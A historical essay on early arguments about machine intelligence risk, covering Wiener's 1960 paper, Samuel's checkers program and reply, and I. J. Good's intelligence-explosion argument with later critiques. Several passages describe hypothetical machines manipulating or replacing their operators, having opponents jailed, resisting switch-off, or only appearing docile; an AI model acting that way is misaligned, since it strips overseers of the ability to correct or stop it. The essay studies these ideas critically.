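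Wiener's other warning concerned instructions. In "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs, a father uses a magic talisman to wish for money and gets it as consolation after his son is killed at work. Wiener thought a decision-making machine that could not learn would be as literal-minded as the talisman. He thought a machine that could learn was more like the genie that a fisherman lets out of a bottle, because nothing obliged it to make decisions that people would accept. So in the early 1950s he treated literal obedience and learning as dangers of two different kinds of machine.

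### Samuel's checkers program

In the 1954 text, Wiener wrote that it was still too early for a chess machine that learned. Samuel chose checkers, which is simpler, and completed his first program on an early IBM computer, the 701. According to the Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, IBM's president, Thomas J. Watson Sr., said before a demonstration that it would raise the company's share price by 15 points, and it did.

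Samuel's program could not follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it chose its moves by scoring them. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), explains the method with three features of a position: command of the board, mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and the number of pieces. The program multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. With weights of 9, 4 and 4, for example, the score is

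9 × command + 4 × mobility + 4 × pieces

Suppose one move leads to a position with values of 1, 3 and 2 for the three features, and another leads to values of 2, 1 and 1. The first scores 29 and the second 26, so the program plays the first. If the weights were 10, 3 and 2 instead, the scores would be 23 and 25, and it would play the second. The weights therefore determine the style of play. A program that never changes them has what Wiener called a rigid chess personality, and an opponent who finds a trick that beats it can keep using it.

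A learning program keeps a record of its games. From time to time it stops playing and looks for weights that would have scored positions higher if they occurred mainly in games it won, and lower if they occurred mainly in games it lost. It then plays with the new weights, and a trick that used to beat it may fail. Wiener wrote that in this way the machine will "continually transform itself into a different machine".

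In his 1959 paper on the program, Samuel reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time, to play better than the person who wrote its program. Wiener gave somewhat longer times, 10 to 20 hours in 1960 and "a day or so" in 1964. The difference doesn't affect his argument, because on any of these figures the program overtook Samuel very quickly.

More importantly, the program had beaten Samuel, who said he was no expert at checkers when he began. Wiener reports that Samuel could win again after some instruction and practice. The program was also clumsy at the end of a game because it used one strategy throughout, whereas a player has to manoeuvre into position rather than attack directly when few pieces remain. It also had to work with features that Samuel had thought of. The program therefore showed that a machine could become better than its designer at a narrow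 task, within limits the designer had set. This refuted anyone who thought that impossible, but it was not evidence that machines would surpass people generally.

### The paper of 1960

Wiener made his fullest case on 27 December 1959, in a lecture at the Chicago meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association's journal, *Science*, printed a version in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*.

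Wiener began with a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. This belief, known as the Lovelace objection, led people to a second one, Wiener noticed, that humans can always interfere with a machine they have made. The second doesn't follow from the first. A train contains only what engineers put into it, but a person standing on the track still can't stop it. Wiener rejected both beliefs, but most of his paper is about the second.

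#### Understanding that comes too late

Wiener allowed that people might, in principle, eventually understand everything their machines did. But a machine works much faster than its makers can think, so they may understand how it did a task only long after it has finished, when their criticism can no longer change anything. A driver who reacts too slowly will hit the wall even if he understands cars perfectly. Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines has to keep up with the machines' performance.

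Wiener's account of feedback explains why an off switch is not a sufficient safeguard. A person can correct a machine only if he has information that something is going wrong. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he gets no signals about his body's position. Similarly, the owner of a fast machine could have a working switch but not know when to use it. Turing had spoken of turning off the power "at strategic moments", and Wiener's point was that people might not recognise those moments in time.

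Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed to produce as many bottles as possible. The owner may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The story is not very convincing, since the owner could see the unsold bottles by looking in his warehouse. But it shows that Wiener's argument does not require a machine that learns or has intelligence, only one that follows its instructions exactly.

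#### Levels of policy

Learning makes the problem worse, because the designer no longer chooses all the rules that the machine follows. Wiener explained this by describing how people play chess. A player uses tactics to choose each move. For strategy, he studies the record of many games to see which policies tend to win. He then has to decide how much of that record still applies, since old games become less relevant as players learn more about chess. He may even see that a fashionable policy is about to stop working and return to an older one. Each level requires studying a longer stretch of the past than the one below it.

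Wiener gave naval warfare as another example. Nelson knew how inexperienced the continental navies were compared with his own, so he took risks that would have been foolish against an enemy who always found the best possible reply. Wiener thought that a game-playing machine should likewise learn from its opponents' records.

Wiener compared the levels of policy to the logical types of the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell put classes of things on one level, classes of classes on the next, and so on, and he did not allow statements about all the levels at once. Such statements can lead to paradoxes like that of the barber who shaves all and only the people who do not shave themselves, which implies that he shaves himself if and only if he does not. Wiener concluded that it would be equally futile to look for the best policy on every level. The comparison is loose, because the barber's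 rule contradicts itself, whereas a policy for choosing policies is consistent. A player who kept adding levels would just run out of time and past games.

The levels are more useful for classifying machines. A checkers program with fixed weights is on the lowest level, and Samuel's program, which revises its weights, is on the second. A machine on the third level would revise its way of learning, perhaps by changing how far back in its records it looked. Wiener saw "no specific foreseeable limit" to the level machines could reach. He added that for a long time the brain would still be better on some level, though that level might keep moving upwards.

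This passage contains most of an argument for runaway self-improvement, since a machine that improved its own way of learning could use the improvement to learn faster still. Wiener did not make that argument. He drew a conclusion about the designer, who gives up "an effective understanding of many of the stages" in the machine's reasoning. The designer may not know the real purpose of a move, so he is badly placed to foresee its effects outside the game in time to intervene.

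Samuel's program is weak evidence for this, because a short list of weights is easy to read. A machine with a million weights would be much harder to understand.

#### Getting what one asked for

The war game is a better example than the bottle factory. Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would help to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to train a machine would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change in the meantime. So programmers would have to train the machines on war games, as armies already trained their officers, and somebody would have to write rules for deciding who had won. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice the nation's survival to get it.

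Looking in the warehouse doesn't help in this case, because people would find out that the score was wrong only when the machine acted on it, and by then it would be too late to fix the score.

From this and the stories about magic, Wiener derived a rule. If people use a machine that they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it". The condition about interference is as important as the advice, because people who can stop a machine in time can correct a badly stated purpose and try again. Wiener's danger arises when the purpose is wrong and the machine acts too quickly or irreversibly for anyone to step in.

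#### The intelligent slave

Wiener's fourth claim was that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. A slave-owner wants a slave to be both clever enough to help him and submissive. Wiener supposed that many Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans must have controlled their masters' actions rather than obeyed their wishes. He warned that as machines grew more efficient and worked at a higher psychological level, the machine dominance that Samuel Butler had foreseen would come "nearer and nearer".

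Wiener's comparison of an intelligent machine to a slave can be read in two ways. The slave may have wishes of his own and may outwit his master to get them. On this reading, the comparison assumes that an intelligent machine would also have wishes of its own, and Wiener gave no reason to think so. But the slave might also dominate without resisting anyone, because a master who always takes the advice of somebody cleverer has given up control, even if the adviser is perfectly loyal. Wiener's other writings fit this second reading better, but he did not say which one he intended, and the word "slave" suggests the first.

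Wiener ended the paper by applying the idea of different speeds to scientists. Science develops so slowly that fifty years of it are like a day in a person's life, so no scientist lives to see most of what his work leads to. He thought this was a reason to doubt that people should always use new powers as fast as possible.

### Samuel's reply

Replying in *Science* on 16 September 1960, Samuel insisted that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the main steps of his argument. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are either its programmer's or "subsidiary intentions", which the machine derives from them by following rules the programmer has also specified. It cannot do anything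 until somebody has told it how to proceed. Samuel wrote that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

This is a fair answer to the comparison with slavery, because a slave had purposes before anyone enslaved him, while Samuel's program had none until he wrote it. Samuel was also entitled to point out that computers are not like genies, since Wiener had brought them up.

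But Wiener's main examples don't depend on a will. The bottle factory and the monkey's paw have no wishes of their own, and the war machine destroys its own country because it follows the rules for scoring the game. In the early 1950s, Wiener had even made much the same point as Samuel, writing that machines threatened people through "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not through an independent will. Samuel (1981) quoted the sentence and agreed with it.

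Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in depends on what counts as putting something in. Samuel put in the rules of checkers, a list of features and a method of adjusting the weights. The weights depended on the games, and Ashby had already explained that a machine can gain more from its experience than its designer knew. If the games count as input, Samuel's claim is true, but it no longer implies that the programmer can tell what will come out. Wiener made the same point four years later, arguing that Samuel should have had no trouble beating the program if he had foreseen everything it would learn to do. Instead, it beat him fairly consistently for a considerable time.

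Samuel's most interesting idea, that of subsidiary intentions, supports Wiener because it describes how a machine without a will can cause harm. If the factory's programmer intends it to make as many bottles as possible, it might order more glass, rent more warehouses and spend the last of the owner's money on both. Each step follows from the programmer's intention by his own rules, yet he would have forbidden every one if he had thought of it. Samuel was right that the machine's intentions come from people, but that does not mean people would approve of them.

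Samuel's choice between believing in magic and believing that people are mechanical also leaves out the obvious possibility that a machine can follow fixed rules and still surprise the person who wrote them. Accepting this doesn't require giving up human free will. His points also have no bearing on speed, since a programmer who wrote every instruction can still discover his mistake after the machine has finished.

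Samuel could have made a stronger case by arguing about engineering rather than about whether machines have a will. He could have said that people test machines on small jobs before trusting them with large ones, that they can build in limits and alarms, and that no sensible government would give a war machine control of its missiles. Wiener would then have had to show that people would neglect these precautions. He later came to think they would, and spent much of his last book explaining why.

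### Samuel's second thoughts

More than twenty years after his reply, Samuel returned to the subject at the request of P. R. Masani, who was editing Wiener's collected works. Masani had sent him "The Future of Automatic Machinery", an essay that Samuel treated as Wiener's view in 1952. Samuel found it level-headed, but he thought Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. In a draft of his comments, Samuel wrote that people who shared the essay's point of view were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

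This accusation is hard to reconcile with what Wiener wrote, since he blamed people far more often than computers. Samuel's criticism of Wiener's forecasts was more justified. Wiener had expected the automatic factory too early because, like most people at the time, he underestimated how hard it would be for a machine to see and handle things. He had also thought that filing, translation and similar information work would stay beyond computers for a long time, but computers had advanced most in that kind of work.

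Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, concluded that Wiener's fears had been "largely unjustified". This was a reasonable verdict on the first two decades, since no computer had started a war or ruined a country by then. Samuel also suspected that Wiener would have been even more afraid if he had foreseen chips with a million circuit elements on a square centimetre, but he did not explain why that greater fear would have been a mistake.

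### Why people would hand over control

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener dropped his earlier division between literal machines and learning machines, and said that automatic devices that learn would be literal-minded too. This improves on the 1954 text, because a machine can learn only if it has some measure of success, such as winning at checkers. Anything the measure leaves out does not affect what the machine learns. It may find very inventive ways to win, while what counts as winning stays fixed. Learning therefore leaves the machine literal-minded and gives it more ways to fulfil a badly stated wish.

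Wiener also explained why people would fail to take precautions. Some were what he called gadget worshippers, who admire machines for being free of human slowness and error. Others wanted to use a machine to avoid responsibility for a terrible decision. He compared this to issuing some blank cartridges to a firing squad, so that no soldier has to believe he killed the prisoner. He expected the official who started the next atomic war to ease his conscience in the same way.

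Military planners had a further reason to deceive themselves. Nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so all estimates of the damage were guesses. By guessing low, people could pass as patriots and avoid telling the generals and the missile companies that their work had lost much of its purpose. Wiener thought that many people who programmed war games would therefore forget the consequences, like the father in Jacobs's story who asked for the money and forgot to say that his son should survive.

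The book contains more practical advice than the 1960 paper. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He wanted people to check a machine's progress at intermediate stages, as they do in their own work, instead of waiting for the final result.

Wiener proposed that an expert translator teach a translation machine by correcting it, because nobody could reduce good translation to a set of rules. He thought the machine might eventually need little further teaching, but he still wanted an expert in the office whose judgement people could trust.

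Wiener considered fail-safe devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, necessary but not sufficient. An engineer who knows that a pump may explode can design it to empty itself instead, but he cannot design against a danger that nobody has recognised. The same objection applies to the limits and alarms that Samuel might have proposed.

### How much did Wiener fear self-improvement?

Two of the three subjects of *God and Golem, Inc.* are machines that learn and machines that reproduce. If Wiener had feared that machines would design ever better successors, the book would have been a natural place to say so.

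His method of reproduction differs from von Neumann's because it needs no written description. It copies what a machine does instead of how somebody built it. Wiener started with a set of standard electrical devices, F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on, which can be combined to imitate almost any machine that turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. The unknown machine, F, is then roughly equal to

F = a₁F₁ + a₂F₂ + a₃F₃ + …

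and the problem is to find the numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. The standard devices have a convenient property. If an engineer feeds the same random electrical noise to two different ones, multiplies their outputs together and takes the average over a long time, the result is 0. If he does this with two copies of the same device, the result is 1. Now suppose that the unknown machine is 3F₁ + 2F₂. When he tests it against F₁, he gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 0, which is 3, and when he tests it against F₂, he gets 2. These measurements can set the dials on a blank machine automatically, and the blank will then behave like the original.

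The result is less impressive than von Neumann's in one respect, because somebody has to supply the blank machine ready-made. Wiener noted that small errors in copying would pass to later copies, so machines could in principle evolve by natural selection. He did not say that they would become more capable than people, or that anyone should worry about it. He expected the comparison between machines and living things to disturb people, as Darwin once had.

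He was more direct in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview that U.S. News & World Report published on 24 February 1964, a few weeks before he died. Asked whether machines might learn more than people, Wiener replied that they certainly did not at present and would not for a long time, "if ever". If they did, it would be because people had stopped learning. He expected machines to become much more sophisticated within about a decade. When the interviewer asked about machines smarter than man, he answered that this would be "suicide", not assassination by the machine.

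In these answers, self-improvement ranks low among Wiener's fears. He cared about learning because it hides a machine's tactics from its designer and makes a machine that takes its instructions literally more resourceful. He did not describe a machine that designs a better one, which then designs a better one still. His remark about levels of policy leaves room for something similar, but he also expected the brain to stay ahead on some level for a long time. He kept returning to the dangers of speed and badly stated purposes, both of which can arise with machines that never improve.

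In the interview, Wiener put human laziness before either of them. He said robots taking over the earth would remain science fiction unless people got into the habit of leaving everything to "Tin Mike", his name for the obliging machine. People could no more unlearn how to build computers than Adam and Eve could return the fruit, but they could still decide when to use computers. He pointed out that a country with a new weapon does not have to use it immediately. He wanted machines to show what would happen if somebody pressed the nuclear button in various circumstances, and especially when not to press it. Asked whether people were using computers intelligently, he said they were in 10 per cent of cases.

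## How did I. J. Good turn the fear into an argument?

In papers he wrote between 1951 and 1965, I. J. Good made the argument for runaway self-improvement that Wiener had stopped short of. He knew the early machines well. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he was the main statistician under Turing at Bletchley Park and helped design the second version of Colossus, an electronic codebreaking machine. After the war he lectured at Manchester University while engineers there were building one of the first stored-program computers.

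Good later traced his idea to a review he wrote in 1951 of Douglas Hartree's introduction to calculating machines. Hartree had left open whether machines would ever think for themselves. Good replied that if future machines could do so, existing ones presumably could too, though perhaps inconveniently, because they would need only a suitable program and a supply of random numbers. He thought a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to being his superior when "the machine could do its own programming".

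Good did not explain why he chose that threshold, but one plausible reason is that a computer's program largely determines what it can do, so a machine that writes its own programs can raise its own ability. He took the idea further seven years later in a lecture at IBM.

### The IBM lecture

IBM hired Good for a few weeks around the end of 1958, partly to evaluate the perceptron. This was a network of artificial nerve cells that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed to sort shapes into classes without a precise program for recognising them. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the printed version of his lecture, Good (1959) thought little of Rosenblatt's mathematics, since Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems. But Good approved of Rosenblatt's aim of building a machine that forms concepts its builders have not given it.

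A learning machine needs a method for changing its own procedure, and Good called this method a procedure "of type II". A machine that also improved this method would show learning of type II, and so on for higher types. Wiener described a similar hierarchy in Chicago six months after Good's paper came out.

A machine can keep improving itself only if it can tell when a change is an improvement. Von Neumann had not explained how a machine could come up with a better design, but Good at least identified a missing part, a test for "better". He suggested that a machine able to detect an improved way of classifying its experiences could reward itself, and so improve without any response from a teacher. In simple cases, such as sorting points into clusters, statisticians could already measure how well a classification separates them. For harder cases, Good thought the machine would need a measure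 of how simple a description is. People without an adequate measure rely on aesthetic pleasure instead, and he wanted machines to have a similar bias towards simple hypotheses.

At the end of the paper, Good imagined that somebody had built a good enough machine, for perhaps $100 million. Its owners could put it to work "designing an even better machine", and an "explosion" would then clearly occur. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. Whether this led to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem. Good concluded that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings, but he did not say how.

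Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. He counted the billions of nerve cells in the human cortex as a reason against an early date. In favor of one, he expected that within ten years electronic parts would work perhaps a million times as fast as nerve cells, and he pointed out that engineers can choose what to try next, while natural evolution is wasteful and blind.

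### Why Good wanted work on ordinary computers

Good also thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was "somewhere near to the critical size". The term "critical size", which von Neumann had also used, comes from nuclear physics. When uranium atoms split, they release neutrons that can split other atoms. In a small lump of uranium, most of these neutrons escape through the surface, so each split causes fewer than one further split on average and the reaction dies out. In a large enough lump, each split causes more than one, and the reaction grows.

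If Good was right, people would have no very good machine for years and then, with little warning and after a very short transition, a great many exceedingly good ones. Some researchers were trying to imitate the brain's structure, while others wrote programs for ordinary computers to play chess or prove theorems. Good supported both approaches, but he considered the programs "especially important" because they would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

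Good wanted more work on ordinary computers and did not ask anybody to slow down. He presumably thought this work would produce moderately intelligent machines before anyone could build an artificial brain of the critical size. But good programs might also help engineers build the artificial brain sooner, which weakens his recommendation. Good expected the best machines to combine a general-purpose computer with a partly random network.

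The critical size and the explosion are separate claims. An explosion could follow even if machines became very useful long before they could redesign themselves, and a machine that became useful only at a certain size might then stop improving. R. A. Fairthorne gave Good some support for the idea that size matters, warning him privately that experiments on artificial neural networks could be very misleading if the networks had too few parts.

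### One machine under the United Nations

In 1962 Good edited *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection of half-developed scientific ideas, and contributed an essay on thinking machines, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. It described how people might reach the intelligence explosion in stages. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could then probably build one with the intelligence of a human baby, and for a small percentage more they could reach "the baby Newton and better". They could educate this machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

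Good based the stages on a comparison with evolution, which took billions of years to produce a human baby, with human forms present for only about the last million. He inferred that most of the difficulty comes early. But the time evolution took to produce an ability is a poor guide to how hard engineers would find it. Computers could already play draughts, which no lizard can do, but no laboratory machine could move around like a lizard.

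Good expected medicine and other sciences to make "giant strides every month" after the explosion. The machines would also have to give political and economic advice to deal with problems they had caused, such as unemployment from efficient robots and overpopulation from the elimination of disease.

Good wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he thought the two machines might hold a summit conference by satellite and would "presumably decide to connect themselves together". He called this a possible route to world government. Good gives no reason in the essay for expecting the machines to join. If they had the aims of rival governments, they would have as much reason to compete as the governments had, unless the machines had already stopped serving those governments.

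Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He admitted that he might be wrong, and that people might have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information.

### The argument of 1965

The best-known version is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which he based on talks from 1962 and 1963. Most of the paper is about how the brain might store meanings and recall them. The argument takes up only a few sentences near the beginning, and with its unstated steps filled in, it goes like this:

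1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. The better machine could design one that is better still, and so on.
5. So if anybody builds an ultraintelligent machine, there will be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence will be left far behind.

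Good called the event an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that it would "unquestionably" follow the building of an ultraintelligent machine. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Both that forecast and his date of 1978 proved wrong.

Good's definition guarantees that the machine is a better designer than any person, but not that it can design a machine better than itself. For that, Good also needed the fact that people designed the first machine. If that machine was the best they could design, and it is a better designer than they are, then it should be able to design a better one.

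This reasoning holds only if the method people used to build the first machine can also produce more intelligent ones. The philosopher David Chalmers made this point in 2010 in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", a careful treatment of Good's argument. People already produce human-level intelligence by having children, but getting better at reproduction does not produce geniuses. Programming and machine learning look more promising, because people can refine a program or enlarge a network.

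The British scientist B. V. Bowden had made a similar but cruder point on television in August 1962, when he said there was no reason to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good took this as proof that highly intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine of only ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence "at double the cost".

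Good gave no evidence for the factor of two. Chess programs show how such a thing can happen, since one that plays as well as a person will usually play better on a faster computer. They also show that the amount is hard to guess, because the number of positions multiplies with every extra move the program looks ahead.

Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a very large artificial neural network, with many parts working at once. Its teachers would reward and punish it as they might a child, and it would learn ordinary language so that they could teach it quickly and it could later teach them. Other machines would design its successors, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The people in charge would therefore understand each generation less than the one before.

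### What each redesign has to yield

The weakest part of the argument is the phrase "and so on", because improvements can continue forever and still add up to very little. Good did no calculation, but a simple one shows he had to assume that the improvements would not shrink too quickly.

Suppose a machine starts with an ability of 100, and its first redesign adds 10. Each later redesign adds r times as much as the one before. After n rounds, the total gain is

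10 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

If r is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. If r is 1, every gain is 10. If r is 1.5, they are 10, 15, 22.5, 33.75 and so on. The machine's ability then develops as follows:

| Rounds of redesign | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | 119.4 | 150 | 231.9 |
| 10 | 119.98 | 200 | 1,233 |
| 20 | just under 120 | 300 | about 66,600 |

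With r at 0.5, the machine improves in every round but never reaches 120. With r at 1, it improves steadily and without limit, but this is not an explosion. The gains themselves grow only when r is above 1. All three machines fit Good's description of a machine that can design a better one, so we cannot tell from the description alone which of them we would get.

A more able machine is a better designer, which raises r. But designers usually make the easy improvements first, so later ones are harder to find, which lowers r. If the designer's skill grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements, r is above 1. Economists would call this a question about returns to effort, and logic can't settle it.

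The time each round takes also matters. If r is 1.5, but the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the last, ten rounds would take 1,023 years. If r is 1 and each round takes half as long as the one before, the machine could in theory complete any number of rounds within two years. But if r is 0.5, the machine will never get past 120, however fast the rounds are.

A low value of r is also less reassuring than the table suggests, because the limit depends on the size of the first gain. If the first redesign added 500 instead of 10, a machine with r at 0.5 would level off at 1,100. It would still far surpass its designers, even without an explosion.

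### Diminishing returns

Good knew the improvements might run out. In a note to his 1962 essay, he suggested that a brain with too many nerve cells might be impossible to organise and become "mentally unbalanced", just as businesses and countries can grow too large. This would explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are.

Good preferred other explanations. Nerve cells may already be as small as they can get before their signals become too noisy, and heads may be about as large as they can get before people become top-heavy. Neither limit applies to a machine, which can be as big as a building. Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. If there was one, he hoped that specially bred human geniuses might find a way through it. His reply removes one reason for expecting a ceiling, but it does not show that r is above 1.

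Chalmers stated the assumption openly. In his version, an increase in intelligence must bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10 per cent better than its designer, an ability of 100 grows by 10, then 11, then 12.1, so r is 1.1. It reaches about 670 after twenty rounds and more than a million after a hundred. Chalmers defended the assumption by comparing Turing with an average person. He thought the difference between their abilities was fairly small on any absolute scale, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

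The comparison is suggestive, but nobody has a scale for measuring how much more intelligent Turing was than an average person. Turing also built on the work of many other mathematicians and engineers, so some of what his intelligence seems to have achieved was due to theirs.

In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the risks of artificial intelligence, looked to human evolution for evidence of how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzees' and broadly similar in design. A large brain uses a lot of energy and makes birth dangerous, so natural selection would have stopped enlarging it if the extra tissue had soon become useless. Yudkowsky concluded that the benefit of additional brain tissue had not fallen off steeply over that range.

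This is better evidence than Good had, but it concerns a different process. Evolution enlarged the human brain; our ancestors did not use their growing intelligence to redesign it. People also owe much of their advantage over chimpanzees to language and to knowledge passed down from earlier generations. Yudkowsky did not claim to have measured the return, and said the question needed research.

The economist Robin Hanson challenged Yudkowsky on different grounds in 2008, in a debate they later published as a book. They discussed an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its own tools to make better tools until it can suddenly "take over the world". Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. He argued that tools have helped to make better tools for centuries. A lathe can make parts for a better lathe, and engineers use computers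 to design computers. Economies have grown as a result, but no single workshop has left the rest of the world behind.

Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something comparable to the invention of animal or human brains. On this view, ordinary tools do not improve the mind that uses them, so the human designer remains a bottleneck. Good's machine would replace the designer. This explains why past growth may be a poor guide, but it is not positive evidence that r would exceed 1. Hanson's example is strongest against the claim that a single project would pull ahead. If many firms' machines improved together, there could still be an explosion, but it would look more like very fast economic growth.

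### Problems that thinking alone cannot solve

Good's 1962 essay ends with a bracketed objection signed "A. Ed.", presumably by an associate editor, since Good was the book's main editor. The editor suggested that some problems might take even a very good artificial intelligence a long time to solve, and that people might sometimes get clues from experiences that nobody could translate into machine language. The editor's example was psychical research, where many of the best scientists had made no decisive progress in decades.

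It was an unfortunate choice because there may be nothing to discover. The objection is much stronger for problems that need experiments. If doctors must follow patients for five years to find out whether a drug is safe, the trial takes five years no matter how clever the person or machine that designed it is. Good's "giant strides every month" in medicine would then be impossible, at least for treatments with slow effects.

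A more intelligent scientist needs fewer experiments, because he chooses them better and learns more from each. More importantly, the intelligence explosion requires rapid progress only in the design of machines, not in every science. Good noted in 1962 that programmers could already modify programs in minutes rather than weeks, and they can test many changes just as quickly. New electronic parts take longer, because somebody has to build the factory. Machines that improved mainly by rewriting programs might therefore advance much faster than medicine. If each improvement needed new hardware or a long trial, the rounds would take longer, and progress might be too slow to call an explosion.

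### Is intelligence one quantity?

The table represents ability as a single number, but a person can be very good at mathematics and bad at judging character. If intelligence is a collection of separate skills, it may make no sense to say that one machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than another.

Good's definition avoids this difficulty, because an ultraintelligent machine has to beat everybody at everything. But it is stricter than the argument requires. A machine that was poor at poetry and politics could still start a series of improvements if it was good enough at designing machines. Good's 1951 threshold, a machine that can do its own programming, was closer to what the argument needs.

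However, starting the argument from a narrower ability leaves a gap. A machine that became superb at programming and used this skill to improve itself would not necessarily get better at medicine or at managing people. Chalmers accepted this and divided the assumption into two parts: some ability must feed its own growth, and the other abilities we care about must increase along with it. The second part might be true of only some skills. Machines might then far surpass us in engineering, as Good concluded, without leaving human intelligence behind in general.

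Good also considered whether a machine might refuse to design a better one. He recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refused because it did not want to lose its job, and he replied that a selfish machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. The owners might also refuse, and Chalmers listed both disinclination and deliberate prevention among the things that could stop the process. The argument shows at most what a machine could do, so a forecast also needs a reason to think people will let it do so.

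### How to stay in control

In the 1965 paper, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the sentence often leave out this condition. The article is an extract from his book on the dangers of artificial intelligence.

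Good's condition is nearly circular, because people would have to trust the machine to tell them how to control it before they knew how to make it trustworthy. The condition might still be met, since a machine might answer questions honestly before its owners knew how to control its more powerful successors. But Good did not say how to make the first machine docile, or how to tell a docile machine from one that only appeared docile.

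In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) again expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. He now proposed an association to deal with the dangers, though neither Turing nor Ashby had proposed anything like it. lukeprog reproduces several passages from the paper, including Good's hope that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed "the implications and the safeguards". Good argued that even if the chance of an early ultraintelligent machine was small, the effects would be so enormous that it was not too soon to start.

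The same paper explains why people could not rely on switching off the power. In the passage that lukeprog quotes, the machine begins by recommending who should operate it and that they be paid well. It chooses older men who are not worried about losing their jobs, and later replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, eventually has them imprisoned or executed.

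Ashby's planning machine had persuaded people to lock its power switches in the "on" position, and Wiener had warned that people might not know when to use a switch. Good's version focuses on the person who controls the switch. A sensible employer might accept each early recommendation on its merits, and by the time the pattern is clear, nobody who could act has a reason to.

The story assumes that the machine wants to stay on. Good did not argue for this, though a machine with almost any task has some reason to avoid being switched off before it has finished. He concluded that people must keep an eye on the machine's "motivation", if possible, "just as we should with politicians". The comparison is not very encouraging, since voters often fail to work out what politicians want, and the motives of a machine may be harder to work out than those of another human.

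In his last paper on the problem, *Ethical machines*, which lukeprog dates to 1982, Good (1986) asked what the machine's motivation should be. He imagined a machine that would read the literature on ethics, infer consistent principles and work out what they imply in practice. He thought fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people, were a useful start but no help with questions of quantity, such as how to divide scarce resources. He favoured a machine that would maximise expected utility, which means weighting the benefit of each possible outcome by its probability. Its designers would have to decide how to compare one person's benefit with another's and how much weight to give to future generations.

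Philosophers had failed to settle such questions in 2,500 years, so Good suggested building the ultraintelligent machine first and asking it to solve them, an approach he said "cannot be ruled out". This is circular in the same way as his 1965 argument. A machine without sound ethics might give an answer that suited its own aims, and people who could recognise the right answer would have less need to ask the machine.

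### Survival or extinction

The 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good wanted the machine built soon, even though it worried him. He gave little argument for the claim that survival depended on it. He wrote that such a machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might be able to solve the social problems it created as well as those due to "microbes and men".

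Good tried to estimate what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth in money. Somebody had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth £100,000 million or more to the world, and Good thought the machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would provide more than about £100 million, a thousandth of a keynes, to build it. On these figures, the investment would break even if it had one chance in a thousand million of success.

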